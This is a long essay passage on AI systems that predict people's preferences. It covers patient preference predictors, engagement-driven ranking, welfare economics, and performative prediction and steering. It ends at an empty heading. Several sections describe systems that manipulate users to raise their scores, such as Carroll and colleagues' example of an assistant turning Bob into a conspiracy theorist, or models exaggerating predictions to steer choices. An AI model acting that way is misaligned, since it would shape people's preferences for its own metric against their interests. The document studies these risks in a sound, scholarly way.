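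The personalised predictor was still unfinished when Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a version under development. This version presents people with medical scenarios and tracks how the weight they give to long life, comfort, independence and the burden on others shifts between situations. Their answers are a more promising source than old emails because the questions are about the decisions the system will have to predict.

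### Whether group statistics are the wrong kind of reason

Suppose the children learn that 70 per cent of women of their mother's age, education and religion would refuse dialysis in her state. Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor say this is a fact about other women. They compare relying on it to sentencing an offender according to how often people of the same race reoffend. Even if the forecast were accurate, deciding this way would not treat the person as an individual with her own reasons.

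The comparison with sentencing is imperfect because a court imposes a penalty the offender doesn't want, while the predictor is meant to give the patient what she wants. Patients may also prefer accuracy to a more personal kind of reasoning. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Wendler and others asked 1,169 people to imagine losing capacity after a car accident. Of these, 78.9 per cent wanted a predictor to play a part in the decision and 15.2 per cent did not. If the mother had said she wanted a predictor, her children would be following her own choice of method by using it. But that argument doesn't cover people who would object or who were never asked.

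The personalised predictor is meant to answer the objection by drawing on the patient's own words, but it may do so only in part. Code & Cure reports that, in the Swiss study, demographic facts predicted people's wishes better than their values did, even though the fullest model included both. An LLM trained on someone's emails might likewise infer her age and education and predict mainly from those.

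In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reply that predictors could be useful even if the objection succeeds. When a patient has no relatives and has left no record of her values, doctors must decide what is in her best interests. Information about what similar people want is then less controversial, because nobody presents it as her own choice.

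### Whether prediction requires understanding

Before they built their own predictor, Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient means understanding the personal reasons behind her wishes, which takes long experience of her as a person. Earp and colleagues doubt that this understanding is necessary. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, it helps his family to know this even if nobody knows his reasons. They add that relatives' scores suggest knowing a patient well doesn't often lead to accurate predictions.

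They also think an LLM could help relatives examine a patient's reasons. In their example, the LLM cites a 1990 email in which a man called John told a friend that he would never want to be kept alive like the friend's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke. The email is relevant, but an LLM can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, so relatives would need to read the email and judge how much it mattered.

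### Unreliable records and changing wishes

Many people use social media to present their lives as they want others to see them, and they may keep quiet about death or religion for fear of disapproval. A predictor trained on their posts could therefore reflect that image instead of what they are really like. Earp and colleagues largely accept this about social media and suggest relying on interviews, questionnaires and health records where possible. They also cite evidence that people who feel able to be themselves online post more often and reveal more. That might help identify whose posts to trust, but it doesn't show that the posts predict treatment choices. Their better reply is that people also present themselves selectively when they discuss future care with a doctor, for instance by stressing family or religion.

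Even sincere wishes can change as an illness develops. Prince and colleagues cite a systematic review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. They reply that relatives and anyone else predicting for a person who cannot answer face the same problem. A personal model could have an advantage over an old directive if it included what the patient wrote in the last few weeks. But even recent data may not show how illness would change someone who has never been seriously ill, because she may have written nothing about it.

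It is hard to check whether a treatment decision matched what the patient wanted. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues say that this problem affects every method, including asking relatives. They propose testing predictors on people who can still decide, by comparing predictions with their answers to imagined scenarios. Where possible, researchers could also study people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. These tests allow a fair comparison between relatives and software, but both may perform differently in a real emergency.

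People also disagree about which answer counts as correct. Earp and colleagues agree with the bioethicist Schwan that treatment should fit the patient's deeper values rather than match what she would have chosen. For example, a terror of needles shouldn't lead doctors to withhold a drip from an unconscious patient. This aim is sensible, but it weakens the case for predictive systems based on accuracy scores, because those scores measure whether a system reproduces what people say, including answers that come from fear or a mistaken belief about resuscitation.

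### What happens to the relatives

A predictor could make it harder for relatives to be heard. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that a family struggling with a painful choice will find it hard to resist a system that offers a direct, numerical answer. Other critics fear that relatives who disagree with the system will have to prove their case against it. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal that would give an algorithm authority ahead of family members when the patient has no legally authorized representative.

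Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave responsibility with doctors and relatives. They point out that doctors already expect families who disagree with them to give reasons. A prediction that conflicts with a son's view might also lead him to ask whether he is following his mother's wishes or avoiding his own grief. They acknowledge that the conflict could add to his stress, and no trial has shown which effect is more common.

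Making the tool optional protects families, but relatives who feel certain are likely to decline it, and some of them will be wrong. Requiring it would reach those relatives but also disturb people whose confidence was justified and had spared them some of the distress of deciding.

The people who would use such tools are divided. Refolo and colleagues report that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates in one interview study favoured predictors, while some opponents feared that hospitals would use them to limit expensive treatment. German doctors in another study were more hesitant. They worried that they would not be able to explain the predictions and that patients would lose their individuality, but they also thought the tools might save time and reduce bias.

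### Marchegiani's dilemma

Four weeks after Earp and colleagues published their replies, a new objection appeared in Marchegiani (2026), *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, using the abbreviation for the personalised predictor. Beatrice Marchegiani, of the University of Oxford, argues as follows:

1. The patient's digital records either contain evidence of her own values that bears on the decision or they don't.
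2. If they do, relatives and doctors would do better to read that evidence directly, so the predictor is unnecessary.
3. If they don't, the predictor falls back on patterns from the general population, so it is unhelpful as a guide to her own values.

She says reading the evidence is better than fine-tuning a predictor on it, because fine-tuning discards the context. A remark the patient made as a joke, or in a bad mood 15 years ago, becomes one more piece of text. The predictor also gives an answer when there is no real evidence, perhaps in the patient's own style, and her children could easily mistake a guess about people like their mother for something she believed.

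Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead. It would search the records for relevant passages and show them word for word, with their date, source and setting. It would sort them into those for and against the treatment, and the family and doctors would then weigh them. For John, it would show the 1990 email without the prediction.

The April paper could not address this argument, but some of its points apply. A patient may have left hundreds of weak clues about risk, dependence and pain. Statistical models are good at combining such clues, so a predictor might add something even when no single passage is decisive. Marchegiani's retriever also leaves relatives to weigh the passages, and the 2006 review found that relatives predicted no better when they had discussed the patient's wishes with her. Marchegiani's objection is stronger against a predictor that does not show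 its evidence. Developers could combine the two approaches in a system that shows the passages first and labels any prediction as an estimate, with a warning when the prediction rests mainly on demographic facts.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, who criticized the personalised predictor on other grounds, suggested using it while the patient can still decide for herself. The system would draft an advance directive from her records, and she would correct and approve it. She could strike out a wish the system had inferred from an old joke and add one she had never written down. If she later lost capacity, her children would have a decision she had made herself and need a prediction only for situations the directive didn't cover.

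## Whether predicted choices show what is good for a person

The fourth step in the argument is that satisfying a person's predicted preferences serves that person. But if the traveller takes the 6 a.m. flight to Madrid every month and regrets it every time, a site that predicts her choice perfectly and books the flight for her is booking another flight she will regret.

### When more use means less benefit

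In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may love them and want more, or he may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at how much he ate can't tell which, and refilling the bowl could make things worse, while refilling a bowl of salad would be safer.

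Their mathematical model leaves out greed. The platform wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account what the impulsive self is likely to do. The model has four quantities:

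- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self has had enough after 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no benefit and cost W each. So, on average,

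session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The user doesn't open the app if her welfare would be negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants to watch five videos on average and gains 1 from each.

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos watched | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

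Her sessions are longest, at ten videos, when p is five-sixths, where her welfare is zero. If the videos become any more moreish, she quits. A platform that tracked session length would see steady improvement until she suddenly left.

Longer sessions can also mean that she is better off. If the platform finds videos that hold her reflective interest for longer, raising q to 0.875 while p stays at zero, she watches eight videos on average and her welfare is 8. The platform would see the same average in the third row of the table, where her welfare is only 2. Moreishness is not always harmful either, because a gripping video may also be a better one. If v = 2 + p, her welfare grows until p is about 0.55 and she watches about six videos. As p rises further, her welfare falls, reaching zero when she watches between 14 and 15 videos.

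The model assumes that users know their own weaknesses well enough to avoid an app that would harm them. Someone who underestimates the pull of the next video would keep opening the app even though it made them worse off. Kleinberg and his co-authors also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. This assumption is reasonable for crisps, but some people's reflective selves are too strict, and an evening of silly videos may do them good.

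### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. That ranking predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. A "yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1.

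| Average score | Latest tweets | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the latest tweets. Their behaviour therefore favoured the ranking, but when asked, users preferred it only slightly overall and did not prefer it for political tweets. The tweets it selected were also angrier, by about half a standard deviation, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents.

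These results support a weaker conclusion than the common complaint that platforms show people what they hate. The gap for political tweets is only 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and people wanted most of what the ranking chose. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling through them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different ranking by taking the ten tweets that each person had rated highest, out of about 20. These tweets were less angry and made readers happier. They also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but about as many on the other side. The simulation could draw on only a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Still, it suggests that a platform that gave people what they asked for might show them fewer opposing views, which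 some would regret on reflection.

Platforms rarely have survey answers to learn from. Milli and her co-authors describe a system by Agarwal and others that uses when people return to a platform instead of how long they stay. This fits the two-selves model, in which the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But people may also return out of habit, so this method too assumes that a certain behaviour reflects their real aims.

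### Why behaviour can't separate aims from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a system that could predict everything a person will do could not work out from her behaviour alone what she is trying to achieve. It would also need some assumption about how her choices relate to her goals.

Suppose R measures how much the traveller wants each of three flights, and scores them 9, 6 and 2. If she perfectly maximises R, she takes the flight that scores 9. If we reverse the signs, the flights score −9, −6 and −2. A perfect minimiser of these scores, who always ends up with the worst option by her own standards, takes the same flight, which now scores −9.

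The same thing happens with any set of options. If option a has the highest score on R, then R(a) ≥ R(b) for every other option b. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives −R(a) ≤ −R(b), so a also has the lowest score on −R. The woman who always gets what she wants will therefore make the same bookings as the woman who wants the opposite and always fails, and more data can't help us tell them apart. The same is true of people who are only partly rational, since reversing both their aims and the way they pursue them leaves their behaviour unchanged. A third possibility is that a woman who makes these bookings wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

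Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. In any reasonable programming language, turning the maximiser into the minimiser requires little more than two minus signs. Some absurd theories, such as the one in which she wants nothing, are about as short as any theory that fits. A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include the size of each of her biases. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The researchers argue that a realistic account is much longer but do not prove it.

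Nobody believes that the traveller is trying to have a terrible journey, but her bookings can't rule this out because they fit that theory perfectly. People reject it because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". The same problem arises in less absurd cases. A gym member who pays every month and rarely goes may want to exercise and keep failing, or may like belonging to a gym and dislike exercise. Her attendance record fits both explanations, but daily reminders would help her only if she wants to exercise, and would otherwise pester her.

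One useful assumption is that people's errors are random, so they choose better options more often than worse ones. The logit model of flight choice relies on this assumption, which also rules out the perfect minimiser. But the assumption fails when people keep making the same mistake. A man who is trying to lose weight but buys a pastry every time he passes the bakery will look like a man who simply wants pastries. Owain Evans and colleagues instead built specific biases, including present bias, into their software and had it estimate a person's aims and biases together. This works only for biases that someone has thought of in advance.

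Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest using people's judgements of when others are being irrational, since these judgements often agree, though the dispute over Allais's problem shows that they don't always. Asking the person directly helps too, but speech is also behaviour, and taking someone at her word assumes that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth. That assumption is usually sensible, but the choice blindness experiments are a reason for caution.

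### Whether a consistent self lies under the errors

Welfare economists have a version of the same problem. They traditionally treated whatever a person chose as best for her, which doesn't work if her choices contradict one another. In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that still uses only choices. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

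Suppose the traveller tends to pick whichever flight is at the top of the list. She takes the 6 a.m. flight when it comes first and the 9 a.m. flight when that comes first, but never the midnight flight if either of the others is available. Under the criterion, both morning flights are better for her than the midnight one, but neither is better than the other. To rank the morning flights, an economist has to discard some of her choices as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. An observer would treat this as a mistake rather than as evidence that they want to be run over.

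This approach is cautious, but if economists discard few choices, the criterion often doesn't rank the options people care about. To discard many, they need a standard for what counts as a mistake, which the criterion doesn't provide.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the wider practice of correcting people's choices to recover their "true" preferences. They say it treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Economists who reason this way use psychology only to explain the errors. They assume that the inner agent is rational and never explain how it would form its preferences.

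Robert Sugden developed the point in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) with an imaginary character called SuperReasoner, who never lacks information, attention or self-control. In a cafeteria, SuperReasoner might still want the cake more when it is at the front of the display. This isn't an error of reasoning, so removing all such errors would not change it. In the same way, seeing the 9 a.m. flight first may lead the traveller to imagine a leisurely breakfast. She believes nothing false, and there may be no fact about which flight she "really" prefers.

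The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that there is so little evidence about them. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante and colleagues (2016) replied by clarifying which approach they had attacked, and acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse it. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, relies on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on an inner agent who reasons faultlessly. On this view, correcting a person's preferences means asking what she would prefer if her attitudes were consistent.

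That avoids the odd picture of a person inside a person, but there is often more than one way to become consistent. Someone who gives conflicting answers to Allais's problem could change either answer. Infante and his co-authors are therefore more convincing about cases like the order of a list. Their argument is weaker for plain mistakes. If the traveller books the wrong Friday, she will recognize the error once somebody points it out, and software can safely warn her without any theory of her inner self.

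Sugden concludes that economists should aim to give people more opportunities to choose, not to satisfy their purified preferences. This advice is hard for a booking site to follow, because even if the site offers every flight, the order in which it lists them will affect what a customer books.

### Preferences that don't track a person's good

A person can consistently prefer something that is bad for them. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Software could correctly predict that he will mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. The Swiss survey answers about resuscitation had a similar but less obvious problem, since few respondents knew how rarely older patients survive.

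People can also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call preferences shaped this way adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen worried that deprived people learn to expect so little that they understate how badly off they are. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken a year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were typically more deprived. The survey asked about health, not preferences, but a system trained on what such women said or chose could reproduce their low expectations and offer them little.

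Not all adaptation is harmful. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted well. Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their desires from people whose desires change without their noticing, but a record of choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

Some preferences aren't about the person's own life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has a serious illness and hoping that she recovers. They never meet again, and much later she is cured, but he doesn't hear of it. His preference has been satisfied, but his own life doesn't seem to have gone better.

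Philosophers and economists who equate welfare with satisfied preferences have a reply to each case. John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that welfare depends on a person's true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, the man with the petrol has no true preference for drinking it. Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986 by asking what a fully informed person would want for her actual, uninformed self. A fully informed traveller would not need a map, but she would want her uninformed self to have one. A preference theorist can answer Parfit's case of the stranger by counting only preferences about a person's own life, although it is not always clear which preferences those are.

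Adaptive preferences are the hardest case for this reply. A woman who grew up believing that university is not for people like her might learn every fact about universities and still not want to go. Martha Nussbaum concluded that a society should guarantee things such as health and education, whether or not people have learned to want them. Preference theorists answer that whoever decides what to guarantee may impose their own tastes. That is a serious worry about companies and governments, but it is no reason to believe that the woman's resignation is good for her.

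The reply also weakens Harari's argument considerably. A system that predicts bookings learns what a woman chooses with her current knowledge and habits. The more information and careful thought the theory adds, the weaker her record is as evidence of the preferences that count. Hausman's own position fits the evidence better. He holds that welfare does not consist of satisfying preferences, but that preferences are good evidence of welfare when people are well informed and are judging what will benefit themselves. The traveller's choice of seat probably meets those conditions, since she has tried both the aisle and the window, but a person's choice of whom to marry often does not.

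### What an AI assistant should aim at

AI researchers have taken up the same debate because they need to give their systems a goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as basic in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that a single ranking can lose much of what those values mean. A man who can't decide between caring for his mother and taking a job abroad may not have a ranking for a machine to learn.

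"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should be aligned with standards that suit their social roles, rather than with people's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good travel agent, for example, mentions a long layover, doesn't take secret commissions, and checks with the client before spending an extra £300. The agent can do all of this without a complete model of the client's preferences.

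A preference theorist can give two replies. The first is that Russell uses the word "preference" to cover everything a person might care about, including values, and that a machine unsure of someone's preferences has a reason to ask. The second is that the standards for a role themselves depend on preferences, since a travel agent's main duty is to find out what the client wants. The second reply is right, but it makes preferences evidence that the agent uses to do its job, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. The first has a drawback, because if preferences include everything a person cares about, then satisfying them means advancing her aims, and some of those aims may require her to sacrifice a great deal.

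*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a person has preferences at several levels, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. OpenAI gave a practical answer in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, its public document on how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach. Under the guidance, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value.

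In Spec passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its models to look beyond a user's literal instructions and consider how the user might respond to an overlooked consequence or a chance to think again. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can say they might regret it. But it should not act on a private theory of what the person "really" wants, or treat its forecast as "a decision the user has already made". If the traveller asks for the 6 a.m. flight, an assistant that follows the Spec could remind her how she felt last time and would then book it.

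This gives an instruction authority that a prediction lacks, much as doctors follow a patient's directive over a confident prediction of her wishes. An instruction can still be a slightly worse predictor than past choices, as in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. The reasons to follow instructions are that the assistant may be wrong about the person, its maker has interests of its own, she can correct an instruction more easily than a hidden inference, and choosing for oneself has value.

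In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is the right distinction, but the company can't draw it from session lengths alone, as the model of two selves shows. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. One hard case arises when two instructions conflict. Suppose that in January the traveller tells her assistant never to let her book a flight before eight, however much she insists, and in March she insists. The simplest rule is to follow her latest instruction, but that would make the January one pointless, since she gave it because she expected to insist later. Refusing would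 follow the January instruction, but she may have a new reason to leave early that the assistant has no information about. The assistant could remind her of the January instruction and ask what has changed.

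## How predictive systems change and narrow preferences

The traveller's instructions in January and March conflict because she wanted different things each month, and her assistant may have contributed to the change. If it has listed early flights first since January, she may have grown used to them. A system meant to learn her preferences would then have helped form them.

### From a prediction to new data

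*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions influence people, their behaviour produces new data, and developers retrain the model on those data. On a music service, the cycle might run like this:

1. The service predicts from a listener's history that she will enjoy disco more than jazz.
2. It fills her home page with disco or, if she has delegated the choice, simply plays it.
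3. She hears more disco, gets to know it better and comes to like it more.
4. The service records what she played as evidence of her taste.
5. Its developers retrain the model on the new record, which contains more disco than before, and the cycle starts again.

Even if her taste never changed, the second step would bias the record towards disco. The third step is harder to prove. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 1,000 people stated their beliefs on six topics, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that simple changes to how the feed selected and ranked posts could substantially influence those beliefs. But a belief someone states just after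 reading three posts is very different from a taste that develops over years.

### Predictions that change their own targets

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and congest it.

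The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made reliable economic forecasts impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers would take a road if the forecast were zero, and that share falls by 6 percentage points for every ten points added to the forecast. A forecast of 50 per cent then comes true. No such forecast exists for the box that always flashes the other light, because it jumps from one colour to the other.

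Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however people respond to the predictions. The paper also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

### Raising accuracy by changing people

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their theory with a biased coin, but their formula works equally well for films. Suppose a service has two equally large groups of viewers. Left alone, people in one group choose a thriller over a romance 70 per cent of the time, and people in the other group do the reverse. The more confident the service is that someone will choose their group's favourite, the more prominently it displays that film. As a result,

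actual chance = 0.7 + 0.25 × (predicted chance − 0.5).

If the service predicts that people will choose the favourite 70 per cent of the time, they choose it 75 per cent of the time. After its developers retrain the model, it predicts 75 per cent, and the actual figure rises to 76.25 per cent. After a few more rounds, both figures settle at about 76.7 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model.

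The stable prediction does not have the smallest error. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the prediction and the person's choice, which counts as 1 if they pick the favourite and 0 if not.

| Predicted chance | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |
| 100% | 82.5% | 0.175 |

The service does best by predicting 90 per cent, although this overstates the actual chance by ten percentage points. The exaggeration pushes more people towards their group's favourite, which makes their choices easier to predict. If people had kept choosing the favourite 76.7 per cent of the time, a prediction of 90 per cent would have had an error of 0.197, which is worse than the stable model's.

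Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of predicting well "learning" and "steering". A system learns by fitting people's current behaviour, and it steers by moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In this example, retraining alone never leads to the 90 per cent prediction. But a company could reach it without meaning to steer anyone, by trying several versions on real users and keeping the one with the smallest error.

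Stability also doesn't prove that a model has identified what people want. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a proof by Farina and Perdomo that many common methods of updating a model lead to a form of stability regardless of how people respond, as long as the company picks at random among the versions it has used.

Steering complicates Harari's claim that machines will predict people's preferences better than people do. A service's match rate on its own users doesn't show how much of its success comes from having changed their preferences. Measuring that would require a comparison with people who chose without seeing its recommendations. The digital twin studies largely avoid this problem because they compared predictions with answers that people gave without the twins' advice.

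### Whether to serve the earlier or the later self

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI system should aim for when it can influence the preferences people use to judge it. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it might soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that would once have horrified her.

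In their second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He objects at first, so the first video scores −100. After that he approves, and each further video scores 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will change him if it has at least three chances to act.

Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule would harm Derek, a character in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit. Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will hate the life once he has it.

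Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system changes Bob early so that he approves later |
| The person's at the end | Bob's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | Derek is stuck as a poet, and nobody can outgrow a bad preference |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still harm Derek |
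| The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | The system may offer clickbait |
| One chosen set of preferences, such as fully informed ones | Somebody has to decide which set is right, and pursuing it may change the person |
| Every self the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

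Making a system plan less far ahead prevents slow manipulation, such as changing Bob over three steps, but it doesn't prevent clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

The last rule in the table is the safest but too strict for a tutor or a therapist, whose job includes changing people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is best in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

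### How AI agents narrow the range of choices

In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School and her co-authors measured a related danger, that people's choices become more alike or less varied when AI agents choose for them.

Their first study used records of 1,000 American Facebook users, who had made about 110,000 decisions to follow a page. For each user, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs of pages the user already followed. It did this both as a generic agent with no information about the user and as a personalized agent that had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line summary of their status updates. The researchers compared the agents' picks with a random pick from each pair. After they removed unusable answers, 42,003 pairs remained.

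In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, making 12,097 choices in all. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same lists. The personalized agent used a summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages.

The table shows differences from the human baseline in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Choices are more distinctive if fewer other people make them. Topical range measures how evenly the choices are spread over categories such as comedy and drama. To measure psychological range, the first study compared the personalities of each page's followers, while the second compared the wording of the items' descriptions, which is a much looser measure.

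| Agent | Distinctiveness | Topical range | Psychological range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Study 1, personalized | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Study 2, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Study 2, personalized | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

The generic agents favoured popular options in both studies, overwhelmingly in the second. Personalization weakened this tendency in the first study and reversed it in the second. But the personalized agents also narrowed the range of each person's choices, although the range of topics hardly changed in the second study.

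In *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (CBS News, 2026), Matz says that language models predict what is most likely, which is "by definition" average. This description fits the generic agents but not the personalized agents in the second study, which chose less popular items than people did.

Most of the effects in the first study are small, and its baseline is weak. Users had already chosen every page on offer, and the researchers compared the agents with a random draw rather than with a new choice by the user. The second study is more convincing because people and agents chose from the same lists.

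The second study also includes a small version of the feedback loop. Some agents received the person's choices from the same list and picked new items one at a time, with each pick added to the record before the next. The range of topics they chose was 1.58 standard deviations below people's, compared with 0.04 below for agents that had the same information but picked everything at once. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because a generic agent with no record of its earlier picks also chose from fewer topics when it picked one item at a time.

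Participants who chose for themselves saw the lists either in random order or in an order that ChatGPT had produced for a general audience or for them personally. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. This suggests that delegation narrows choices more than advice does, at least when people can still see all the options.

Matz and her co-authors ask how delegation shapes "who people become", but neither study answers that question. Nobody had to watch the films an agent picked, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone's taste had changed afterwards.

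### Evidence from Spotify and Netflix

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which more personalized recommendations increased use of the service. They also narrowed the range of content each person consumed, while increasing the differences between people. The personalized agents in Matz's second study also made people's choices narrower but more distinctive.

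*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in 2025. One group kept the old recommendation system, while the other received each improvement as Netflix introduced it. The improvements shifted viewing away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles towards moderately popular ones. The number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2 per cent, about twice the percentage increase in total plays.

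This counts against the simple view that better prediction pushes everyone towards the same few hits. Aridor and colleagues suggest that weaker systems recommend hits because they can't predict who would enjoy a less popular title. However, the researchers all worked for Netflix during the project, and they compared a newer system with an older one, not with no recommendations. Viewers can also play more titles without broadening their taste, for example by adding another thriller to the many they already watch.

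### Knight's model of accurate but boring recommendations

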